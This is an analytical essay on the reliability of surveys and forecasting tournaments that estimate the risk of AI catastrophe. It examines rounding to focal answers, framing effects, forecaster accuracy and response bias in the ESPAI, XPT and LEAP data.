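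The result for 100 is convincing evidence that rounding alone doesn't explain these answers. About 6 percent of the people who answered 100 died within the two years, while the line predicts about 2.5 percent for those who answered just below 100. When the age in the question was ten to fifteen years away, people who answered 100 survived only about as often as the line predicts for people who answered between 30 and 45 percent.

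The 13-point gap at 0 is weaker evidence than it looks because of the conversion to two years. At a constant death rate, a 1 percent chance of living another ten years implies a 40 percent chance of living another two, since 0.4 to the fifth power is about 0.01, but an answer of 0 stays at 0. The gap therefore compares people who answered 0 with a point on the line far below any real non-focal answer. Willis's line predicts two-year survival of about 82 to 86 percent for someone who answered 1 percent. The people who answered 0 survived at a rate of about 85 percent, which is compatible with rounding.

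A 0 was still clearly not an accurate forecast. If 85 percent survived each two-year period, about 44 percent would be alive after ten years. The true figure would be lower because death rates rise with age, but it would still be far above half a percent. An answer of 1 percent was also inaccurate, so the problem seems to be very low answers in general.

People who answered 50 survived about as often as the line predicts for people who really meant 50 percent. This is consistent with the "just unsure" result, because people with no idea of their chances would survive at roughly the average rate, which in this sample was only two or three points below the prediction for 50.

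### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers are much better with numbers than the typical respondent in a household survey, so they should give fewer focal answers, but still some. Among the Dutch respondents who typed their answers, the more numerate gave focal answers 9 percentage points less often than the less numerate, but they must still have given them more than a quarter of the time. In the Health and Retirement Study, college graduates gave focal answers to about 60 percent of the questions, compared with about 85 percent for people with only elementary schooling.

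There is little direct evidence on specialists. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, developed two methods for estimating how many 50s in a set of answers are excessive and spreading the excess over other values. They applied both methods to the judgments of experts in groundwater pollution, so they evidently thought that technical experts might also overuse 50.

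The subject of the AI surveys makes vague answers more likely. People judging their own survival can draw on life tables and the ages at which their relatives died. An AI catastrophe has no base rate (a record of how often similar events have happened), and most researchers have little control over whether one occurs. Asking about a share of a population reduced the number of 50s in the 2000 study, but that isn't possible here because there is only one humanity.

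In the 2022 ESPAI, at most 9 percent of respondents answered 50 for extremely bad outcomes, whereas 25 percent answered 0. Presumably this is partly because many researchers think catastrophe is unlikely. The format probably matters too, since someone with no idea how to divide 100 percent among five outcomes is more likely to write 20 for each than 50 for extremely bad outcomes.

Even a few answers of 50 that mean "no idea" can distort the average for a rare event. Suppose 95 researchers give catastrophe an average probability of 5 percent and five others answer 50 because they have no idea. The mean rises from 5 to 7.25 percent, and those five answers account for more than a third of it. On a survival question, such answers have little effect on the average because the true chance is often not far from 50 percent.

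### Telling the meanings apart

A researcher who answers 50 may believe that catastrophe is as likely as not, or may have no idea. The anonymised ESPAI responses could help distinguish these cases, because some respondents answered both the five-outcome question and a direct question about extinction. Someone who put 45 percent on extremely bad outcomes and then 50 on extinction is consistently pessimistic, while someone who put 20 on each of the five outcomes and then 50 on extinction probably meant "I don't know" both times.

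Researchers can run a check like Gouret's on answers about different dates. If someone answers 50 percent for all three dates in an ESPAI question about how soon AI will be able to do a task, they probably haven't formed a view, because the chance should be higher for later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute could look for the same pattern in LEAP's answers about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

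The median answer at the Harvard event on AI risk was the 40 to 60 percent bracket, which is harder to interpret. A very worried person might choose it, but it is also the natural choice for someone with no idea of the probability.

A 0 can mean at least three things: that catastrophe is impossible, that its probability is below half a percent, or that the respondent rejects the question. Finer response options can identify the small probabilities. During the swine flu pandemic, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people for their chances of catching the virus and of dying from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1 percent then saw more options within that range. This reduced the number of 0s, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour, so at least some of the people who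 first answered 0 differed in their beliefs.

ESPAI had no such step, but a respondent who gave extremely bad outcomes 0 percent and later gave extinction 0.1 or 1 percent had probably rounded down the first time. Only 4 percent of answers in the XPT were 0, which suggests that few people who consider the question at length think extinction from AI is impossible. The XPT is weaker evidence of how many of the 0s in ESPAI are rejections, because people who find the question absurd are unlikely to join a tournament about it.

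A respondent's answers in the other four boxes can also help explain a 0. A researcher who gives extremely bad outcomes 0 percent and extremely good ones 60 seems to accept that AI could transform the world and to be confident that it will go well. One who puts all 100 percent on "more or less neutral" may be dismissing the whole scenario, or may sincerely expect that even machines better than humans at every task would change little. ESPAI also asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of such machines. If the 0s came mainly from people who had thought about this very little, it would be risky to read them as considered judgments that catastrophe is impossible.

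## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

People who already have a probability in mind should give the same number however a survey words the question, but people who make up an answer on the spot will be influenced by details such as the examples in the question or the answer scale. A large framing effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by the wording or format rather than the subject, is therefore a sign that many people had no firm belief to report. ESPAI is useful for studying such effects because AI Impacts tried different wordings on comparable groups.

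### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of the 2023 survey, after everyone had answered the five-outcome question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of an extinction-level outcome using one of three wordings. About half of the respondents saw a version in which "future AI advances" caused the outcome. A quarter saw one in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the first version with "within the next 100 years" added.

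| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

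The last column includes people who answered exactly 10 percent. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues label the chart of these shares "10% or higher".

The control version should not get higher answers than the general one, because every outcome that counts for the control version also counts for the general version. If humans lose control of AI systems and die out as a result, AI advances have caused extinction. The general version also covers other outcomes, such as terrorists using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. Yet the median for the control version is twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but no single consistent set of beliefs would lead to both medians.

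The median doubles mostly because answers cluster at 5 and 10 percent. The shares of respondents answering 10 percent or more differ by only 4 points. If 4 percent of respondents had chosen each whole percentage near the middle, the same gap would have moved the median by 1 point instead of 5. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.51 × 0.49/661 + 0.47 × 0.53/1,321), or about 2.4 points. The observed gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten.

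The wording seems to have a real but small effect. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is 2.7 standard errors. The control version also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5 percent against 15.7, although only about 150 people answered each version that year. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. A specific account of how something happens can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Some respondents may also have read the control version as "if humans can't control these systems, how likely is extinction?" On that reading, a higher answer would be consistent.

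As expected, the answers were lower when the question included the words "within the next 100 years". The share of researchers who answered 10 percent or more fell by 6 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. This gap is larger than the one that doubled the median, but here the median stayed at 5 percent. Judging by the means, researchers put about nine tenths of the total risk in the next century. They may think the danger will come that soon, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

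AI Impacts argues that the three versions together show a median of at least 5 percent for the general risk, because a group that sees a 5 percent chance within a hundred years must see at least that much over all time. But by the same argument, the control version would put the general risk at 10 percent or more, and the people who answered the general version gave a median of 5 percent. The inference is valid for researchers whose beliefs are consistent, but as a group these researchers are not quite consistent.

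### A larger gap between the two types of question

The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. This gap is much larger than the one between the versions, and chance can't explain it. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes should be the higher of the two, because an extinction-level outcome would normally count as extremely bad, and because the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, which ought to raise the probability of catastrophe.

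The gap probably arises partly because people with no idea write 20 in each of five boxes but 50 in a single box, but this can't explain all of it. To produce a gap of 7 points, about a quarter of respondents would have to move from 20 to 50. The middle half of answers to the general extinction question spans 19 points and includes the median of 5, so the top quarter starts at 24 percent or lower. People guessing 50 would have to make up nearly all of that quarter.

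Question order may also matter, because respondents reached the extinction questions after thinking about AI's effects for a quarter of an hour. Or some respondents may not regard every permanent loss of human power as extremely bad. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Whether researchers seem to have become less worried also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes in the five-outcome question fell by 5 points, but the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7 to 16.2, and the mean for the control version fell only from 20.5 to 19.4. The 2022 samples for the two extinction questions were small, but the change that AI Impacts recorded in the general question is still nearly three standard errors from a 5-point fall.

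Some changes of wording don't matter. AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the 2023 respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and combined their answers. Respondents chose one of five options from "much less" to "much more", which is easier to do consistently than giving a probability.

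### All tasks or all occupations?

Wording has a much larger effect on the answers about timing. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence, which ESPAI defines in terms of tasks, would be feasible. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labor", defined similarly but in terms of occupations, would be feasible. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

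The forecasts put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. The gap also appeared in both earlier waves, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

This may not be a framing effect, since respondents' answers could be consistent if they took the two descriptions to mean different events. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and point out that the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so anyone who expected a war or a collapse in research had a reason to give a later date for occupations. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people thought of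 physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions asked about feasibility.

The questions asked before the occupations question may also have affected the answers. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

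In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, which is closer to the 24-year estimate for all tasks than to the 93-year estimate for all occupations. This weakly supports the earlier date, because it concerns one area at a time and assumes that progress continues at a constant rate.

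### Years or probabilities?

AI Impacts' questions about dates provide a cleaner test. Half of the respondents receive three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that AI will reach a milestone by each. The other half receive three fixed probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 percent, and give the number of years until the milestone becomes that likely. A researcher who thinks there is a 50 percent chance within 20 years can express that belief in either format, so the format should make no difference.

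In the 2023 survey, the wording changed the answer by a factor of two. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Both groups considered the same event under the same definition, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. It has appeared in every wave. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 wave, describes similar effects in all of the survey's prediction questions and in the pilot studies.

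One plausible reason is that the fixed-probability format requires respondents to name a year by which the milestone is 90 percent likely, which is awkward for anyone who thinks it might never happen. If asked about three fixed years instead, the same person can easily write 5 or 10 percent for each.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. Their forecast of 24 years, or 2047, is a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the forecast also depends on analysts' judgment about how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and how to combine the curves.

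ESPAI has not included a fixed-probability version of the extinction question, such as "In how many years will the chance that AI has caused human extinction reach 5 percent?" The timing results suggest that answers to it might differ from answers to the existing version, which has a 100-year deadline.

A LEAP question about the pace of progress had a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but reworded its report in late 2025 after readers objected. Someone could be almost certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose rapid progress without believing that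 rapid progress has a 23 percent chance of happening. Combining LEAP's separate catastrophe estimates for slow and rapid progress into one requires the probability of each scenario, which this question does not measure.

### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The most extreme example of a change in wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The 912 respondents were all college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who worked with the institute on one of its reports about the tournament. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate is between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts.

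The institute then asked members of the same sample again, after showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

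The experiment changed the format and introduced the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

A follow-up provides separate evidence that the examples matter. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list", which is a ranking rather than an estimate. The median of 1 in 15 million is also suspiciously close to the probability in the newborn president example.

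The format itself could also affect answers. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election victory, and long odds used for lotteries. People also generally perceive "1 in 20 people" as riskier than "5% chance", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A respondent who wants to convey only slight concern might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But that finding is about numbers people read rather than numbers they give, and it probably explains little of a 750,000-fold drop.

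In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader proposed a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the odds format. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Tiny estimates from the first group would be due to the examples, and tiny estimates from the second would be due to the format.

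The examples gave respondents information about lightning and presidents but none about AI, so they are not a good reason to treat the lower figures as a correction. An answer of 1 in 30 million implies that AI-caused extinction before 2100 is a hundred times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning in their lifetime. Few members of the public could have grounds for such extraordinary confidence about an event with no base rate.

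Comparisons can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true answer of around 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote about a risk with good statistics, but it suggests how a comparison might help someone with relevant knowledge but no feel for the scale.

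Karger guesses that most people can't tell very small probabilities apart. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who in his paraphrase called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

### Would experts move as far?

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, doubts that AI researchers who answer 5 percent really think the probability is tiny. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001 percent but who felt they should enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that if 5 percent means less than 1, it is unclear what the many answers of 10 and 50 percent mean, and that it would be strange if many researchers held beliefs above 10 percent but hardly any held beliefs around 5.

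This is convincing for people who have a definite, very small probability in mind, but less so for people who have no definite probability in mind. The public respondents also gave answers of a few percent at first, when they could have written 0 or 1, and many of them later accepted odds of one in millions. They probably had a vague sense that extinction was unlikely and expressed it in whatever numbers the question made natural, rather than rounding up a tiny probability. The answers of 10 and 50 percent don't rule out that some researchers did the same.

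Grace also argues that people who think more about AI risk will come across other rare dangers. If comparing AI with those dangers permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI should give lower numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. However, worried people have more reason to think about the subject, which could hide any lowering effect of that thinking.

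She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the extreme drop only once, and that it would still be unclear whether the lower answers are more reliable. Grace and colleagues cite framing effects in their own survey as a reason not to rely on the exact forecasts. In the preprint, they allow that the drop in the public survey might also occur "at some scale" among AI researchers, although expertise and quantitative training might reduce it.

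An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. Another commenter agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered experts' estimates a thousandfold, a median of 3 percent would become about 1 in 33,000.

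The XPT gives some reason to think that AI experts would keep their estimates. They could enter tiny fractions of a percent, spent months on the questions and argued with superforecasters whose estimates were far lower. According to Karger, the AI experts' median fell from 6 percent to 3 over the tournament, a substantial drop but much smaller than the public's. However, the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5 percent. These figures may have kept the experts' estimates high, just as the lightning and newborn-president comparisons may have lowered the public's.

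In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, and no such test appears to have been published since. The institute had, however, begun to study small probabilities more generally. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes plans to test whether skilled forecasters can judge them consistently, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Morris notes that people tend to treat a very small chance as zero until someone asks them to consider it, as a survey about extinction necessarily does, and then to overestimate it.

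At the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment on how to ask about such events. Among the first few hundred participants, some methods had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that difference would last.

### What holds across the wordings

In all four ESPAI questions in 2023, the median was at least 5 percent and more than a third of respondents answered 10 percent or more. In each of the three extinction questions, the middle half of answers covers a range 19 to 29 percentage points wide, far more than the 5-point difference between the questions' medians or means. As long as researchers answer in percentages, the estimate depends more on whom you ask than on which of these versions you use.

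The exact figures vary more with the wording. The median is 5 or 10 percent, the mean ranges from 9 to 19 percent, and the apparent fall in concern after 2022 appears in answers to one type of question but not the other. Even the minimum median of 5 percent holds only within ESPAI, since Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes in 2019 and got a median of 2 percent. All of these questions asked for a percentage without showing any comparison risks, so nobody knows what median AI researchers would give if they saw such risks and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

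## Is there evidence that the answers track real risk?

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts, and if humanity reaches 2100, that outcome will fit answers of 0.4, 3 and 25 percent, since all of them made survival more likely than not. The evidence is therefore indirect and concerns how well the same people predict nearer events, who chooses to answer, and whether arguments change their estimates.

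### Accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions

Participants in the XPT answered 172 questions in 2022, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the scores.

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

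However, individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the step from the 50th to the 84th percentile, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

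Experts and superforecasters nearly tied overall, but they differed on AI. Both groups underestimated its progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
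|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A year after the gold medal, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, according to *hurtling through 2026*.

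Multiplying the experts' advantage across the four rows gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of their view of AI progress. The evidence is weaker than this ratio suggests because the four results are not independent. They all reflect the fact that language models improved faster than people expected. In an earlier forecasting experiment, Jacob Steinhardt found that both groups had underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes his conclusion that performance landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

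The climate questions weaken the case that the experts have better judgment in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but were more accurate only on AI.

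### No link between accuracy and risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If good forecasting led people to low estimates of extinction risk, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates than the least accurate, and they didn't. This weakens a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the AI experts' 3 percent, which is that people who earned their reputation on short-range questions should be trusted more on extinction too. For the same reason, nobody can dismiss the worried participants as poor forecasters, or claim that the best forecasters are the worried ones.

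The result rules out a strong relationship more firmly than a modest one. With about 150 participants, a correlation near zero has a standard error of around 0.08, so a measured correlation of 0.3 would have been easy to distinguish from zero. But 38 questions measure skill imperfectly, which weakens any correlation with it. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is less than two standard errors from zero.

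The scores also combine all subjects. People who were right about AI might have given different estimates of AI risk, but four AI questions with closely related outcomes are too few to tell. Even a perfect measure of short-run skill might not show who can forecast risks out to 2100, because forecasters can't learn from feedback on predictions that distant.

Before any of the questions had resolved, the organisers asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, as a substitute for measuring accuracy. They hoped that people who understood the opposing arguments would do this well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, compared with 7 percent for the fifth who did worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent.

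These differences may be weak evidence about the risk itself. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, so people with typical views tend to predict the group well. Typical views in the XPT were low, with medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. Someone who put the risk at 32 percent would therefore predict others badly even if that were the true risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Some real outcomes are now available and show no relationship, so skill at predicting others' forecasts deserves little weight as a substitute for them.

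### ESPAI's milestones and what has happened since

AI researchers have also made predictions that time can test, in ESPAI's questions about when AI will be able to do particular tasks.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. By its count, AI had achieved 10 of 32 tasks, and the researchers' median forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if all the forecast dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been sooner by the same factor.

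Most of this apparent success comes from predicting the total number of achievements. Giving every task a 28 percent chance, which also implies 9 achievements, would have scored about 0.22, so the researchers were hardly better than a uniform forecast at telling which tasks AI would achieve first. The scoring method rounded their probabilities down, which may have hidden some skill. However, a commenter on the analysis pointed out that respondents to the 2022 survey still placed several tasks years away when AI had already achieved them or would do so within months.

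The 2023 forecasts for mathematics now look too slow. Of the 39 tasks in that year's survey, researchers expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast in the preprint by Grace and colleagues gave this a 50 percent chance within 27 years, or by 2050. The second-longest forecast, at 22 years, was for routinely proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals.

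Three years later, AI helped to solve one of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, had found and released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

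ESPAI's task required the system to solve a famous problem from a list "without more input from humans", as Grace and colleagues put it in the full task description. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But the list could include other long-standing problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. If it fully solved even one long-standing problem this way, it met the survey's condition.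 The theorem-proving task is less clear-cut, because the system also had to come up with the theorems.

A forecast of 50 percent by 2050 leaves some chance of success in 2026, so even a success that met every condition would not prove the forecast unreasonable. But the Riemann proof and the olympiad result in the XPT together suggest that both researchers and superforecasters had a poor sense of how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Results in other fields were mixed. According to Rethink Priorities, by 2023 AI had advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected in text and coding but more slowly in games and robotics.

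The definition of the milestones also makes it easier to detect forecasts that were too late than forecasts that were too early. A task counts as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. If someone does the task before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late. But if no AI has wired a house by the forecast date, for example, the forecast may still have been right, because laboratories may not have tried.

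### What errors about timing imply

Errors about when AI will reach a milestone carry over to estimates of risk only in part. For a question with a deadline, the probability of catastrophe can be split in two:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given such AI).

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 60 percent chance of advanced AI this century and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall estimate of 3 percent. If rapid progress convinces this person that advanced AI is certain to arrive this century, the estimate rises only to 5 percent. A superforecaster who answered 0.38 percent because they gave advanced AI a 20 percent chance would go up to 1.9 percent, still below the AI experts' median. Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between superforecasters and AI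 experts.

ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes has no deadline and assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher could therefore, in principle, be wrong by fifty years about when it will arrive and have no reason to change their answer to this question.

The second factor in the product probably also depends on how fast AI advances, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe or to set up institutions to control it. Experts on the LEAP panel evidently believe this, as their median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the researchers surveyed in 2023 had a similar view, some of them answered with slower progress in mind and would now give a higher estimate.

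The errors also affect how much to trust the researchers' judgment. AI's ability to solve mathematical problems is much closer to their expertise than the fate of civilisation, yet the midpoint of their forecast for a famous open problem was 24 years later than the Riemann proof. This is a reason to be more uncertain about the risk in both directions. People who overestimated how hard it would be for AI to prove theorems may have underestimated the danger from such capable systems, or overestimated how hard these systems will be to control.

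### Who answers the survey?

Even a survey of a well-informed field could mislead if the people who replied weren't representative. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. When Grace (2024) announced the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter argued that researchers who don't worry about AI might have ignored the survey, and that leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60 percent.

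Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by estimating how large the bias could be. Roughly 40 percent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 percent. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 20 percent. He found a threefold effect implausible, because the invitation described the topic as progress in AI and the largest differences between groups such as academics and industry researchers were only about 1.5-fold. A 1.5-fold effect would mean the true share might be 30 or 50 percent, depending on its direction.

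The same arithmetic shows that a modest response bias could move the median of 5 percent. In the five-outcome question, 57.8 percent of respondents answered 5 or more and 42.2 percent answered less. If the first group was more than 1.37 times as likely to reply (57.8 / 42.2), the median for the whole field would be below 5. For the median to reach 10 percent, the bias would have to run the other way and be about 1.6-fold. Either bias is plausible, and the response rates of earlier surveys don't show whether one exists. The 2016 ESPAI had a somewhat higher rate and the same median, while the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a rate of 20 percent and a median of 2.

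AI Impacts has checked for non-response bias in several ways. Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers in Asia replied at 84 percent of the overall rate. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for Europeans and North Americans, so the lower response rate in Asia probably reduced the overall estimate slightly. Most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant relationship with answers about the overall outcome.

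Such comparisons can't detect a difference in opinion between two people of the same age, sex and employer. But unworried researchers could avoid the survey only if they knew what was in it. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Some may have recognised the organisers or followed the invitation's links to earlier surveys. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a way to explain their refusal. Only twelve people did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

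The commenter suggested that higher pay might bring in more of the reluctant experts, but Grace replied that offering $100 in an earlier wave had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

### The researchers who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best evidence against the charge of bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. ESPAI asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. Researchers who recall at most a few conversations about the topic are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about AI.

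There were also too few committed campaigners to have produced the result on their own. Even if the 10.3 percent of respondents who had thought about these impacts "a great deal" all answered 5 or more to the five-outcome question, about 53 percent of the other respondents did too. A milder bias is still possible, in which slightly worried people were slightly more likely to reply.

Respondents who had thought little about the question still know how AI systems work, and that might be enough for a rough impression of what could go wrong. But they may also have absorbed their colleagues' opinions, remembered the 5 percent from reports on earlier waves, or written 5 percent to mean "small but real". All of these answers would be sincere, but only those based on knowledge of AI systems would add much to what anyone could learn elsewhere.

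Christiano considered this a larger problem for interpreting the survey than non-response. In his view, most machine-learning researchers, like most of the public, haven't thought seriously about AI's effects and intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, according to Grace and colleagues. If thinking about the subject leads people towards the truth, the overall median of 5 percent is too low, but the gap may only reflect that worried people think about it more. Professional standing, as measured by citations, made little difference. Among researchers with over 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with over 10,000 citations and 58 percent of all respondents.

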